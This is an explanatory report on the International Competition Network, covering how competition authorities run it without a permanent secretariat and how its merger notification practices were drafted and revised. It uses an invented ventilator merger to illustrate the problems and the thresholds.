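# The International Competition Network: can regulators sustain joint work without a permanent secretariat?

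## What is the International Competition Network, and why was it founded without a secretariat?

The International Competition Network (ICN) is an association of competition authorities, the public bodies that enforce the law against cartels, abuses of market power and harmful mergers. Authorities from fourteen jurisdictions (thirteen countries and the European Union) founded it in New York in October 2001. It has no founding treaty, headquarters or employees. The members do its work with their own staff, mostly by telephone, video and e-mail. They held their 25th annual conference in Manila in May 2026. According to the ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026), they spent the previous year revising their advice on mergers and writing their first guidance on interim measures, the orders that halt a firm's conduct while a case is open. The ICN's history is therefore evidence on whether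 public agencies can keep up joint work for decades with no common staff. The government institutes that test advanced AI systems have faced the same question since November 2024, when they launched their own international network, also without a permanent secretariat.

A permanent secretariat here means a standing staff that an international body itself employs, with its own budget and usually its own premises. The network's current internal rules, the ICN's *International Competition Network Operational Framework* (2025), provide for a "Secretariat", but member agencies supply its staff for two-year renewable terms. The ICN reported in its *Statement of Achievements* (2025) that the job had just passed to a team of agencies centred on the Italian authority.

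### One merger, many laws

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, deals mainly with three kinds of conduct. Rival firms may form a cartel to secretly fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. A dominant firm may use its market power to shut out competitors. Two firms may also merge in a way that leaves buyers with too little choice, so many authorities examine large mergers before completion and can forbid them or demand changes.

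For most of the twentieth century, few countries had competition laws and fewer enforced them. Hollman and Kovacic (2011), in *The International Competition Network*, date the first national statutes to the late nineteenth century, in Canada and the United States. As late as the mid-1970s, they write, only Germany, the United States and what is now the European Union had enforcement programmes that business managers needed to worry about. (Kovacic was then a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission, the FTC, and had taken part in setting up the ICN; Hollman was his adviser.) After the Soviet Union fell, many countries turned to market economies and competition statutes multiplied. In *Designing The ICN*, von Finckenstein (2021) recalls that the World Bank contributed by making a competition regime a condition of its credit. He headed Canada's competition authority at the time and became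 the ICN's first chair. By the autumn of 2001, more than 60 countries were reviewing mergers.

An invented case shows the trouble this caused. A Canadian maker of hospital ventilators agrees to buy a German rival, and between them the firms sell in twelve countries. Their lawyers have to read twelve merger laws. In one country, the firms must notify the authority within a week of signing, long before their papers are ready. In another, the duty to notify depends on market share, so the lawyers must first decide whether "the market" means all ventilators or only portable ones, a question the review itself should settle. In a third, only the Canadian firm has any sales, so the merger cannot change much for hospitals there, but the firms still have to file and wait.

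Suppose eleven authorities approve the deal by spring. The twelfth takes until autumn and then insists that the firms sell a factory the other eleven would have let them keep. The firms cannot sell the factory for one country and keep it for the rest, so the strictest and slowest authority has in effect decided for all twelve.

Real practitioners had much the same complaint. *The International Competition Network*, a 2004 article by two FTC officials, Kraus and Coppola, describes lawyers trying to work out from badly drafted statutes whether a merger needed notifying in any of nearly seventy jurisdictions. Outright disagreement between authorities was rarer but could be serious. Von Finckenstein mentions the merger of the American aircraft makers Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, which American and European officials analysed differently. Cartels raise another difficulty, because no single authority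 can collect all the evidence when the members meet in one country, keep their records in a second and overcharge buyers in a dozen more.

A poor legal test can also harm countries that had no part in making it. Hollman and Kovacic point out that if a large economy applies such a test, companies that trade worldwide may change their conduct everywhere to satisfy it.

### Two proposals and a launch

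European officials wanted binding rules. In 1995, a group of experts appointed by Karel Van Miert, the EU's competition commissioner, concluded that voluntary cooperation would probably not be enough. The group favoured a worldwide competition code under the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments negotiate trade rules and can bring disputes against one another. The European Commission took the idea to the WTO's 1996 meeting in Singapore, and the WTO set up a working group on trade and competition.

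The American response was looser. In 1997 Janet Reno, the US Attorney General, and Joel Klein, her head of antitrust, formed the International Competition Policy Advisory Committee (ICPAC) to study how globalisation affected their work. The committee reported in February 2000 and argued in its closing chapter, *Preparing for the Future*, that the WTO was the wrong place for most competition policy. The WTO dealt with government restraints on trade, whereas mismatched merger filings are not a trade issue, and the committee doubted that a body demanding binding commitments could handle many competition questions well. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, had done useful work on competition for years, but it had only 29 members, which left out many of the newer competition authorities.

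ICPAC therefore proposed a "Global Competition Initiative", open to rich and poor countries, in which officials, firms and other interested parties could consult one another. The committee had observed that countries may be willing to cooperate in earnest without being willing to bind themselves in law. It took the meetings of the G-7 finance ministers as one model, because they showed that governments could seek consensus without paying for a permanent staff. It envisaged a "virtual organization" with "minimal dedicated staff", rather than no staff at all, and assumed that governments and existing international organisations would lend support.

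Klein took the proposal to Brussels in September 2000, as a Justice Department colleague recounted a month later in *Promoting Sound Antitrust Enforcement*, and European Commission officials backed it. In February 2001 the International Bar Association brought more than 40 senior officials and practitioners to Ditchley Park, an English country house, to discuss whether such a network could work. The founders announced the network on 25 October 2001, during an antitrust conference at Fordham University's law school. The ICN lists them as the competition authorities of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and Zambia. They chose to work first on mergers that several countries review at once and on advocating competition to governments and the public.

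The founders kept ICPAC's proposals for open membership and a role for private experts, but they made agencies the members, whereas ICPAC had described governments as participants. ICPAC had also wanted a procedure for mediating disputes between governments, possibly within the new body. The ICN's founding text contains no procedure for disputes.

The WTO proposal was still under consideration when the ICN was founded. According to Hollman and Kovacic, ministers meeting at Doha in 2001 encouraged the working group to continue, although von Finckenstein writes as though the proposal had ended with the failed trade summit in Seattle in 1999. The WTO suspended the group and dropped the subject at Cancún in 2003. Some governments feared for their sovereignty, and others thought that a treaty among such different countries would set only minimum standards. Many developing countries suspected that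 American, European and Japanese interests would use an agreement to force open their markets. The voluntary network and the treaty project ran in parallel for two years, and the ICN's founders could not have known that only the network would last.

### Growth in membership

Sources disagree slightly about how many agencies founded the ICN, because some count jurisdictions and others count agencies. The United States has two federal competition authorities, the Department of Justice and the FTC. In 2002 the Department of Justice described the launch as a joint act with the FTC and 13 foreign agencies, which makes fifteen founders. Kraus and Coppola put the figure at sixteen. The network grew fast, reaching 85 agencies from 76 jurisdictions by 2004. Hollman and Kovacic give 114 members for 2011, based on an interview from the year before, while Coppola (2011), in *One network's effect*, gives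 117 agencies from 103 jurisdictions. The Department of Justice's 2017 press release, *International Competition Network Adopts Recommended Practices*, gives 135 agencies from 122 jurisdictions. By 2022 the network had more than 140 agencies from about 130 jurisdictions.

Current figures are less certain. Uzbekistan's competition authority, in *Today marked the opening of the 25th Annual Conference* (2026), says the annual conference draws about 400 people from more than 140 jurisdictions. The jurisdiction figure cannot be a reliable count of attendance, since Germany's Bundeskartellamt, in *ICN Annual Conference in Edinburgh (#ICN25) from 7 to 9 May 2025* (2025), reported participants from just over 90. It may reflect the membership, in which case the ICN is somewhat larger than it was in 2022.

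These numbers are weak evidence that the ICN does its work well. Any agency tasked with enforcing competition law can join, and members take on no binding duties. A column from the FTC (2020) credits the growth to this simple entry test and the spread of competition laws around the world. The figures do show wide coverage. At least 112 jurisdictions had competition laws in 2010, and a year later the ICN had members in 103. The most notable absentee was China, which then had three competition agencies, none of them members.

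### Convergence, non-binding standards and consensus

The network's purpose was convergence, which Hollman and Kovacic define as broad acceptance of shared standards for the content of competition law, the procedures for applying it and the running of an agency. They reserve "harmonization" for complete uniformity, which they consider neither attainable nor desirable. In the ventilator case, harmonization would give all twelve countries the same merger law. Under convergence, each country would keep its own law and make its own decision, but the authorities would ask for similar information on similar timetables and would leave alone any merger with no real effect on their own markets.

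Hollman and Kovacic argue against uniformity on the grounds that competition law improves by trial and error. The US Department of Justice's reform of its leniency policy in the 1990s gave cartel members strong reasons to inform on each other. The department might never have made the change if it had needed every other country's consent first. Hollman and Kovacic expect standards to spread as individual countries experiment, officials compare results and identify the better practice, and other countries then adopt it voluntarily. They see the ICN's task as speeding up the comparison and the adoption.

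ICN standards are therefore non-binding. The founders gave the network no power to make rules and left each agency to decide whether and how to follow a recommendation. The 2025 rules keep this arrangement. Von Finckenstein thinks the standards still carry weight. He argues that a government must be ready to explain itself if it departs from a practice that leading experts have endorsed, and that adopting the practice gives it a defence against critics at home. Because he helped design the system and is describing how governments ought to react, his argument needs checking against what they have done.

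The ICN decides by consensus, which does not require unanimity. Under the 2025 rules, the Steering Group, the governing committee of up to 21 member agencies, reaches consensus when almost all of its members support a proposal or abstain. Members who disagree may put their dissent on record. A working group that cannot agree sets out the different views in its text.

### Why the founders refused a secretariat

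The earliest and most modest explanation for the lack of a secretariat is in the network's founding text of 2001, the *Memorandum on the Establishment and Operation of the International Competition Network*. The founders wrote that because the work would take place in project-based groups, "it is not contemplated to establish a permanent secretariat for the time being", which left open the possibility of creating one later. They planned to put two to four projects before each annual conference, with an agency in charge of each, and a programme of that size hardly needed a permanent staff.

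They sounded more certain in public. On the day of the launch, Charles James, who had succeeded Klein as head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said the ICN was not a "bricks-and-mortar" organisation with a permanent secretariat or headquarters, according to the department's *U.S. and Foreign Antitrust Officials Launch International Competition Network* (2001).

Most of the ICN's founders had taken part in the OECD's competition work, and that experience shaped the decision to do without a secretariat. Hollman and Kovacic regard the OECD's reputation for ponderous administration as a major reason why the ICN insisted on being a virtual network, with no premises or large permanent staff. Kovacic, who was in many of the early discussions about how to organise the ICN, recalls that many members were determined to keep the OECD's institutional features out of it. By his and Hollman's account,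 the fear was that even an ordinary secretariat would grow into a copy of the OECD's Paris campus and work just as slowly. They still call the staff of the OECD's competition committee "superb".

Von Finckenstein's reason for avoiding a secretariat has more to do with control than pace. A secretariat, he says, "inevitably drives the agenda and produces the main work product". The founders wanted the people who handled cases to write the standards, together with private lawyers, economists and other outside experts, whom the ICN calls non-governmental advisors. He openly says that they also worried about how to keep the agencies with the most expertise in charge, and that they wanted to avoid the situation in UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, where he thinks the developing countries' bloc had too much influence. Having no central staff also affects who leads, because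 it favours agencies that can spare good people.

The founders also preferred agencies to governments as members. An agency can speak for itself in the ICN, whereas officials at the OECD speak for their governments and may have to clear what they say with other ministries. Hollman and Kovacic imagine an OECD call for papers on anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports that a government judges unfairly cheap. A competition agency might have evidence that these duties raise prices for consumers at home. The trade ministry would not want that published under the government's name, so the agency would submit a watered-down paper or none.

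The founders do not explain how this bears on the secretariat, but there is a plausible connection. A permanent staff needs salaries, an employer and some legal standing in a host country, which normally come from governments, whereas an agency can lend an official's time on its own authority. Von Finckenstein stresses that the design required neither government funding nor ratification. The founders also had an earlier model, and borrowed heavily from the memorandum that the International Marketing Supervision Network (1992), an informal network of consumer-protection bodies, had agreed in London nine years before.

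The network also worked quickly. At the first annual conference, in Naples in September 2002, members approved texts from three groups after a single year's work, which von Finckenstein calls "close to lightning speed" by international standards. He recalls that one delegate there agreed with the proposed merger practices but objected to them because his own country's law did not conform. The others assured him that they wanted his opinion as an expert, not his government's position. He relaxed and voted in favour, and several other delegations visibly relaxed too.

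The missing secretariat plays no part in this story. The delegate changed his vote because the text would not bind his country and he was not speaking for it. In a second account, written for the ICN's anniversary booklet, von Finckenstein (2021) attributes the "painfully slow" progress at the OECD to the need for consensus between governments, and Hollman and Kovacic give the same reason for why the OECD took so long to reach a recommendation. A body of governments would need that consensus with or without a staff in Paris. The founders changed the membership, the manner of voting, the role of outside experts and the staffing all at once, so we cannot tell from the quick start in Naples which change produced it.

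Most of this testimony was also given long after the events, by people with reason to be proud of what they built. In the anniversary booklet, von Finckenstein wrongly places the launch in 2000. But he and Kovacic agree on the motives, and James's remarks on the day of the launch are consistent with both accounts.

In the memorandum, the founders assigned the secretarial work to the chair, a post that was to rotate every year, and left the cost of each conference to the host country. Canada took the chair first. Its Competition Bureau drafted the founding documents and became the "de facto secretariat", though von Finckenstein maintains that it only handled logistics and passed on messages, and had no say in the standards.

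## Who does a secretariat's work in the ICN?

The staff of a permanent secretariat typically call meetings, keep records, run elections, maintain a website, manage money, organise conferences and help new members get started. The ICN needs the same work done, but its members divide it among themselves under the ICN's *Operational Framework* (2025). The table below shows who is responsible for each task under the framework. Agency names come from the ICN's statement of achievements for 2025/26 and from an ICN list of posts due to change hands in 2026.

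| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Setting priorities, approving work, admitting members | The Steering Group |
| Calling Steering Group meetings | The chair, or any seven Steering Group members |
| Preparing those meetings and keeping records | The Secretariat (Italy's authority, with six others in support) |
| Running elections | The Secretariat; another office counts the votes if the Secretariat's own agency has a candidate |
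| Maintaining the website | The Secretariat; the Steering Group approves any spending |
| Requesting and managing money | The Secretariat; the Steering Group decides on travel grants |
| Running the programme on each subject | Working-group co-chairs (twenty agencies in 2025–26) |
| Organising the annual conference | The host agency and a planning committee (the Philippines in 2026) |
| Organising workshops | Host agencies (South Korea, Mauritius, Armenia and the Czech Republic in 2025–26) |
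| Helping new members | The Secretariat, and Mexico's authority through a scheme that pairs agencies |
| Speaking for the network | The chair and the Steering Group |
| Looking after the rules themselves | Canada's and India's authorities |

Most of the ICN's work takes place in its five working groups. Each has up to four co-chairs, who serve staggered three-year terms. In 2025–26, twenty different agencies, from the European Commission to the competition authority of Mauritius, held the twenty places, and ten of them were due to step down in 2026. Staggered terms provide some of the continuity that a permanent staff would, because two people who know the files stay on while two newcomers learn them. The rules also call for outgoing co-chairs to help their successors settle in.

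### The Steering Group and the chair

The Steering Group works much like a company's board. It sets the agenda, creates and closes working groups, picks their co-chairs, approves their texts and chooses event hosts. Each agency on it sends its head or a senior official and serves one year at a time.

At least three months before each annual conference, the Secretariat asks all members whether they want a seat on the Steering Group. The outgoing Steering Group then recommends a list, which the whole membership confirms by consensus at the conference, so the outgoing group has a large say in who succeeds it. Under the rules, it should aim to include up to three agencies that did not serve in the previous term, and it may add two seats for such agencies to the usual 21. Among qualified candidates, it should favour those that contribute most and those that have not served recently. These two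 preferences will often conflict, since the agencies that contribute most are likely to have just served.

The Steering Group decides by consensus, which requires "almost all" members to support a proposal or abstain, but the rules do not define "almost all" as a number. If twelve of 21 members supported a proposal, seven abstained and two objected, the chair could reasonably treat that as consensus. With five objectors, the answer would be less clear. Read literally, the rules would allow a proposal with five supporters and fifteen abstentions to pass despite one objection. One safeguard against such thin support is the requirement that members abstain only if they are neutral, so a member who dislikes a proposal is supposed to say so.

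No single agency can therefore block a decision, whereas any member could in a treaty body that gives each one a veto. The rules require members to discuss objections properly and the chair to look for solutions, but the search for consensus must not unduly delay decisions.

The Steering Group elects the ICN's chair by secret ballot in odd-numbered years. A candidate needs more than half the votes, and if nobody gets that, the leading candidates go to a run-off. The chair serves for two years, may serve a second term, and shares the work with up to three vice chairs. The chair sets the Steering Group's agenda, represents the ICN at outside events, and oversees its administration with the Secretariat.

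The limit of two terms matters because Andreas Mundt, the president of Germany's Bundeskartellamt, chaired the ICN for twelve years, from 2013 until May 2025, when he handed over to Andrea Marván, the head of Mexico's authority (ICN, 2026). The founders had planned for the chair to rotate yearly. Having one chair for so long, supported by his own agency's staff, must have given the ICN some of the continuity that other bodies get from a permanent secretariat. Under the 2025 rules, a chair can serve for no more than four years, so the Secretariat has to provide more of that continuity.

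### From one helpful agency to a named Secretariat

The ICN's founding memorandum gave the secretariat's work to the chair's agency, so the correspondence and files were meant to move to another country with each new chair. Within ten years, however, one agency was leading the network while another did the paperwork. In 2011 the chair was John Fingleton, from Britain's Office of Fair Trading, but Canada's Competition Bureau was still the nearest thing the ICN had to a secretariat.

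A factsheet from the ICN (2022) describes the next stage. It says that the network "has no formal Secretariat or premises" and that one member agency, which it does not name, provides a centralised secretarial service. The word "formal" makes the two statements compatible. One agency was doing a secretariat's work, but the network had not made the job an office with a title, a term and a list of duties.

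This informality made it hard for members to know what they could ask of the agency doing the work, or when somebody else should take a turn. In *Vision for its Third Decade*, a review based on surveys of members and outside advisors, the ICN recommended that the Operational Framework set consistent expectations about several matters, including the Secretariat's role. The ICN also suggested adding two coordinators to help the Secretariat, one for communications and one for funding, and said that vice chairs might take on these duties.

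The 2025 rules define the Secretariat but create neither coordinator. The Secretariat still handles communications and money, although several agencies can now divide the work. The rules also spread other leadership jobs more widely. Each working group can now have up to four co-chairs, up from three in 2022, and the network can have up to three vice chairs, up from two.

The reorganisation had already begun when the members met in Edinburgh in May 2025 to adopt the new text. According to the ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2024/2025* (2025), the Italian-led team had taken over by then. With Canada, too, the practice had preceded the rule.

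The other members of the team, according to the list of posts for 2026, are the authorities of Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and the US Federal Trade Commission. Canada is still involved after a quarter of a century. The official reason for the change is to share the administrative work, and the rules encourage agencies to rotate through the Secretariat's roles for that purpose. Although the rules do not mention it, a team also offers some protection if one agency loses its budget or interest, because six others know at least part of the job.

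The Italian authority led the Secretariat at least until the 2026 conference. The Manila agenda (ICN, 2026) lists one of the authority's officials, Michele Pacillo, as "ICN Secretariat" for a session on 5 May that introduced the network to delegates. The rules required the Steering Group to select a Secretariat at that conference and allowed it to renew the existing team. In September 2026 the ICN listed the chair's office and the Secretariat as the contacts for its new work plans, but did not name the agencies that then made up the Secretariat.

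### What the Secretariat can and cannot do

Under section 3.7 of the Operational Framework, one Steering Group member oversees the Secretariat and shares its work with other designated members. The Steering Group chooses these members at the annual conference in even-numbered years. Three months before the current term ends, the chair invites members to apply for any vacancies.

Most of its duties are ordinary office work. It helps prepare Steering Group meetings, circulates documents, answers letters, keeps the records and runs the website. It also helps coordinate events and projects across the network, supports schemes that bring in new members and advisors, and sends members an annual request for money.

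These duties do not include writing standards. The Secretariat works under the direction of the Steering Group and the chair, and it has no power to approve a text or start a project. At least on paper, the 2025 rules do not give the Secretariat the control over agenda and texts that von Finckenstein feared.

The Secretariat still has some influence because it handles the elections. Steering Group members e-mail their votes for chair to the Secretariat, which must keep each agency's choice confidential. If a candidate comes from the Secretariat's own agency, the votes go to the outgoing chair's office instead, and if the outgoing chair is also standing, another Steering Group member counts them. A body with permanent employees would need fewer of these precautions, because its staff would not belong to an agency that might compete for the post.

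The same people often do several jobs. During 2025–26 the Italian authority ran the Secretariat while co-chairing the working group on agency effectiveness, helping to lead a project on cooperation between enforcers, and co-leading an interest group on digital forensics. The ICN also lists Pacillo, the official who represented the Secretariat in Manila, as the Italian contact for the effectiveness group. An official who co-chairs a working group knows what its members need from the Secretariat. But when the Italian authority is busy, several parts of the network can slow down at once.

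Some jobs also go unfilled. The ICN's promotion and implementation team encourages members to use the network's advice. The 2022 review gave it the job of organising help for members reforming their laws, collecting examples of members using ICN texts and running a new discussion group for agencies with little time to spare. In 2024–25 the authorities of Portugal and Mexico and the US Federal Trade Commission shared the team's work. On the 2026 list, only Mexico's authority remains and the other two places are vacant.

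In a smaller case, the working group on dominant firms planned a webinar for March 2025 to encourage members to use its existing texts, then postponed it indefinitely, to be rescheduled only if members showed enough interest. An employer can tell someone to fill a vacant post or run a webinar, but the Steering Group can only ask. Both gaps arose in work to promote existing texts, which has no deadline set by a case or a new publication. Two examples are too few to prove a pattern, but they are a reason to look closely at whether members use the ICN's advice.

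### Hosts, contributions and the travel fund

The agency that hosts an ICN conference does the work that a conference department usually does in a body with a permanent secretariat, and it pays most of the bill. Under the 2025 rules, the host pays for the venue, some of the meals and local organisers. The Steering Group can set minimum requirements before it invites offers to host, including simultaneous translation into English, equipment for remote participants and a city that delegates can reach easily.

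The host may raise the money from any source, but if it comes from outside government, the host must tell the conference planning committee in advance and get the Steering Group's approval. The sponsorship must also not look like a conflict of interest. This precaution makes sense because a company that pays for competition officials' dinner may later need their approval for a merger.

These events are large. About 100 people attended the merger workshop in Mauritius in October 2025, and more than 180 people from 41 countries attended the cartel workshop in Seoul the next month. The Czech and Armenian authorities held workshops in spring 2026, and the Philippine authority then held the annual conference. Hungary's authority agreed to host the next cartel workshop, in November 2026.

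The ICN looks for annual hosts at least two years ahead. The Secretariat invites offers by e-mail, the Steering Group discusses them, and its members send their preferences. The agency with the most support is chosen. For workshops, the co-chairs of the working group run a simpler version of this process and recommend a host to the Steering Group. The merger group, for example, was seeking a host for its 2027 workshop until 8 September 2026.

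The host of the ICN's annual conference changes every year, so a new host could easily repeat the last one's mistakes. The ICN reduces this risk by putting the previous, coming and following hosts on the planning committee together. The coming host chairs the committee, which also includes the network's chair and vice chairs and at least one co-chair from each working group. An agency's staff therefore do part of the job of a permanent conference department for three years in a row. They can watch one conference being planned before they run their own, and then advise the next host.

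The ICN also has a common fund, but no compulsory subscription. The Secretariat asks members for contributions every year, and each agency gives what its own national rules allow. The Operational Framework lists six activities, including giving money or help in kind and taking part in meetings or events, and encourages every member to complete at least one a year. An agency that does none of them remains a member unless it leaves or stops being an eligible competition authority.

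The fund's best-documented use is travel. Eligible agencies can apply for help to attend the annual conference or a workshop, and the Steering Group decides who receives it under separate guidelines. The rules describe this money as "limited" but don't state the fund's size. The 2022 review recommended that the Steering Group revisit the funding guidelines within two years to encourage active contributions from across the membership. That wording suggests too few agencies were paying, although the review gives no amounts or names.

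Individual participants bear other costs. Outside advisors pay their own expenses. English is the only working language, and anyone who submits a document in another language must pay for any translation. This saves the network from employing translators but shifts the burden to agencies whose officials must draft and argue in a foreign language. Of the 52 responses to the review's survey that named a barrier to taking part, 21 per cent mentioned language.

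### How much staff time does the network use?

The ICN publishes no total for the hours its members contribute. The best evidence is a sentence in the 2022 review reporting that responding agencies typically had two to four officials on their international teams who gave the ICN "significant time", and another three or four elsewhere in the agency who worked on particular projects. Some agencies had ten or even twenty people in this second group. Nearly all of the people in both groups had other duties too.

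Converting this into full-time posts requires several assumptions, starting with how many agencies answered the survey. It found that 68 per cent of agencies faced barriers to greater participation, and 52 responses identified the barriers. If every agency that reported barriers identified them, and no others did, about 76 agencies answered. The ICN had 142 members at the time, so about 66 did not.

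The next assumption is what "significant time" means, since it might be half a day a week for one official and half the week for another. The time project staff spend is just as uncertain. The agencies that did not answer the survey probably do less for the ICN than those that did. The table sets out a low, a middle and a high case.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| International officials per responding agency | 2 | 3 | 4 |
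| Share of their time on the ICN | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Other staff per responding agency | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Share of their time on the ICN | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Full-time posts per responding agency | 0.26 | 0.93 | 2.4 |
| Effort of each non-responding agency, compared with a responding one | None | A quarter | Half |
| **Full-time posts across the network** | **about 20** | **about 85** | **about 260** |

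In the middle case, for example, three officials per agency at a quarter of their time make 0.75 of a post, and three and a half colleagues at 5 per cent add 0.175. Across 76 agencies, this comes to about 70 posts. The other 66 agencies, at a quarter of that rate, add about 15.

The range is very wide, mostly because of the guess about "significant time". Only the numbers of officials come from the survey. The percentages are assumptions, and agencies may have overstated their own commitment. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the large teams of ten or twenty and all the unpaid work of outside advisors, of whom responding agencies counted more than 550. Even the low estimate amounts to about twenty people working full time. The members therefore pay for a real amount of staff time, which is hard to see because each agency's share is part of an ordinary departmental budget.

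A central staff would not save all of this time. Officials would still have to attend meetings, comment on drafts and explain their national laws, as they do at bodies that have a secretariat. It is fairer to count only the coordinating jobs. In 2025–26 there were twenty co-chair places, seven agencies in the Secretariat, one chair and five main events to host, or 33 jobs in all. If each job took a quarter of one person's time, together they would equal about eight full-time posts. If each took half, the total would be about sixteen, and if each took all of it, 33. These fractions are guesses as well, and hosting a conference for several hundred people surely takes more work than a share in the Secretariat.

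On these figures, a permanent secretariat might replace coordination work equivalent to between eight and 33 posts. ICN members would have to pay for it openly through a common budget. Today, an agency head can assign an official to the ICN for a day a week without asking another government for anything, but the network depends on dozens of separate decisions to keep lending those officials. Hollman and Kovacic noted in 2011 that older and richer agencies have most of the senior and skilled staff time on which such a network relies.

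## How does an ICN working group produce a recommended practice?

Some of the staff time that member agencies lend to the ICN goes into writing standards. The most prominent are the recommended practices, which members adopt by consensus and apply voluntarily. Coppola, Kraus and colleagues (2020), in *(Nearly) A Century with the ICN*, call them the network's "gold standard". The five write as FTC officials with almost a hundred years of ICN work between them, so they know the process well but are not neutral about it.

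### From work plan to annual conference

A text usually starts as an entry in a working group's plan. Each group proposes a plan for the coming year and a three-year plan, and the Steering Group reviews all the proposals together. In 2025 it approved the annual plans on 16 September, one day before a call to present them to members and outside advisors (ICN, 2025). The next annual conference took place in Manila the following May, so a group that wanted a text ready for it had less than eight months. The Steering Group followed a similar timetable in 2026, approving the plans on 9 September and scheduling the call for 17 September (ICN, 2026).

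The groups make this schedule manageable by dividing the work into small pieces. In the ICN's *Merger Working Group (MWG) Short Form Work Plan* (2024), each chapter of the recommended practices on merger analysis is a separate project. One project was to update the chapter on "unilateral effects", the risk that the merged firm could raise prices by itself. Another covered "coordinated effects", the risk that the remaining firms would find it easier to act together. A third was to write a new chapter on the counterfactual, what would happen in the market without the merger. Different agencies can therefore lead different chapters, and a late chapter need not delay the others. The ICN lists both chapters on effects among its texts for 2025. The group had also planned to work on market definition that year, but the updated text appeared among the results for 2025–26.

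The ICN's rules encourage the co-chairs to hand large parts of the plan to other agencies, which act as project leaders. Any member may join any project at any time. A working group decides what to do and how within the mandate it receives from the Steering Group. It has to go back to the Steering Group if a decision would cost the network money, and again for approval of the finished work.

Some projects start outside the working groups. The host of an annual conference may lead a special project on a subject of its choice, and the Steering Group can launch work that concerns several groups. In 2011, for example, it started one project on cooperation between enforcers and another on fair procedure.

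Coppola and colleagues say that a project typically begins with a survey of members' current practices and a report comparing the answers, after which the group looks for approaches that most members could support. A small team writes a draft, members and outside advisors comment, and the team revises it until the group reaches consensus. The rules define consensus for the Steering Group but not for working groups, so the co-chairs presumably judge when a group has reached it. Once the Steering Group approves the text, the members adopt it, normally at the annual conference.

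### The merger notification practices

The first recommended practices dealt with single mergers that required many filings, the problem that had done most to bring about the ICN. A subgroup of the merger working group produced them. Kraus and Coppola, who both belonged to the subgroup, reported in 2004 that it had thirteen active agencies, the OECD and a committed set of outside advisors. Its members worked through weekly conference calls, e-mails and an occasional meeting.

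To make members' laws easier to find, the subgroup first asked every member with a merger law to put its rules on a single web page and fill in a standard form on the main points, such as which deals firms had to notify. By 2004 the collection covered more than 55 jurisdictions. The subgroup also wrote eight short guiding principles, including transparency and equal treatment of foreign firms, and the members adopted them at the Naples conference in 2002.

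A core group of outside advisors wrote the first draft of the recommended practices. The agencies discussed it and proposed changes. Once they had made progress, the subgroup sent the draft to a wider circle of advisors, and the agencies then discussed the comments. Private lawyers therefore did much of the drafting, but the agencies decided what to accept.

The subgroup also had to invent a format, since the ICN had never issued a recommended practice. It settled on short rules, each followed by explanatory comments. A country with a very different legal tradition could accept a rule, and the comments gave several ways to meet it. The group could also update the comments as members gained experience. According to Coppola and colleagues, every later set of recommended practices has used the same format.

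The members adopted three practices in 2002, on a country's connection with a merger, the thresholds for notifying it and the timing of the notification. They added three or four more at each conference, for a total of eleven by 2004. Two others, on remedies and the powers an agency needs, completed the original thirteen.

The set then stayed largely unchanged until 2016, when the merger group began to revise it. *New Consensus on Merger Procedure and Analysis* (Coppola and O'Brien, 2017) describes this as the first time the ICN had reopened practices its members had already agreed on, although the text of the practices shows that one rule was amended in June 2003, while the set was still growing. The group worked through several drafts in a year. In May 2017 the members adopted a new practice on what counts as a merger and revised those on thresholds and remedies, and in April 2018 they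 amended others, including the one on timing. The ICN's *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification & Review Procedures* (2002) still number thirteen despite the addition, because the rules on connection and thresholds now form a single practice.

### When should a country review a merger?

Lawyers call a country's connection with a merger its "nexus". The 2002 wording, still in the ICN's *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification Procedures* (2016), required only an "appropriate nexus", which each country could interpret generously. Since 2017 the ICN text has required a "material nexus", defined as "a significant and direct economic connection to the jurisdiction".

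A merger can meet this test in two ways, but never through the buyer's sales alone. The first option is that at least two of the firms have significant sales or assets in the country, and in a takeover one of them must be the business being bought. The second is that the business being bought has a large enough presence there on its own. A country that uses the second option should set its threshold "substantially higher", because a merger is less likely to do harm where the buyer has little or no local business.

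Firms should also be able to tell quickly whether they have to file, so the thresholds should use figures that firms can measure and normally have available, such as sales or assets. The text rules out market share as a test for compulsory filing, though it may still matter when the authority later decides whether the merger is harmful.

The ICN sets no threshold amounts, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose five of the countries in the ventilator case adopt the same thresholds. In each country, the firms must notify the merger if the Canadian buyer and the German ventilator business each have sales there of at least €20 million, or if the German business alone has at least €100 million. The German business belongs to a group that also makes hospital beds and is keeping its bed business.

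| Country | Buyer's local sales | Local sales of the ventilator business | Must the firms notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €60 million | €35 million | Yes: both exceed €20 million |
| B | €90 million | €1 million | No: the ventilator business is too small |
| C | None | €120 million | Yes: the ventilator business alone exceeds €100 million |
| D | €30 million | €5 million, plus €200 million in beds | No: the beds are not part of the deal |
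| E | €4 million | €40 million | No: the buyer is below €20 million, and the ventilator business is below €100 million |

The 2017 revision was meant to exclude cases like Country B. If its law required a filing whenever the two firms' combined sales exceeded €50 million, the firms would have to notify, even though the buyer would gain only €1 million of business there. Because the buyer's sales alone would exceed the threshold, it would have to file every time it bought a company anywhere in the world.

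Country E is a harder case. If hospitals there spend €50 million a year on ventilators, the merger raises the German business's share from 80 to 88 per cent and removes a competitor, but nobody has to report it. Simple thresholds will always miss some mergers like this. The ICN text therefore lets a country keep "residual jurisdiction", a power to review mergers that fall below the filing thresholds but still have a material nexus. The country should give the firms some certainty, for example by letting them notify voluntarily and limiting how long after completion the authority can step in.

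The members did not reach a view on another gap. A large firm may pay a very high price for a young company with almost no sales, perhaps to remove a future rival, and a test based on sales will miss the purchase. By 2017 some countries were adding thresholds to catch such purchases. A footnote in the ICN text calls it "premature" to change the practices, and says only that any new thresholds should be clear and that the merger should have a material nexus to the country.

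The practices would remove several of the ventilator makers' original difficulties. Under them, the country that demanded a filing within a week of signing should drop its deadline if it also forbids the firms to complete the deal before clearance, because the firms already have good reason to file promptly. It should also let them file before signing, based on a letter of intent. The country with a test based on market share should replace it, and the country where only the Canadian buyer has sales should not require a filing.

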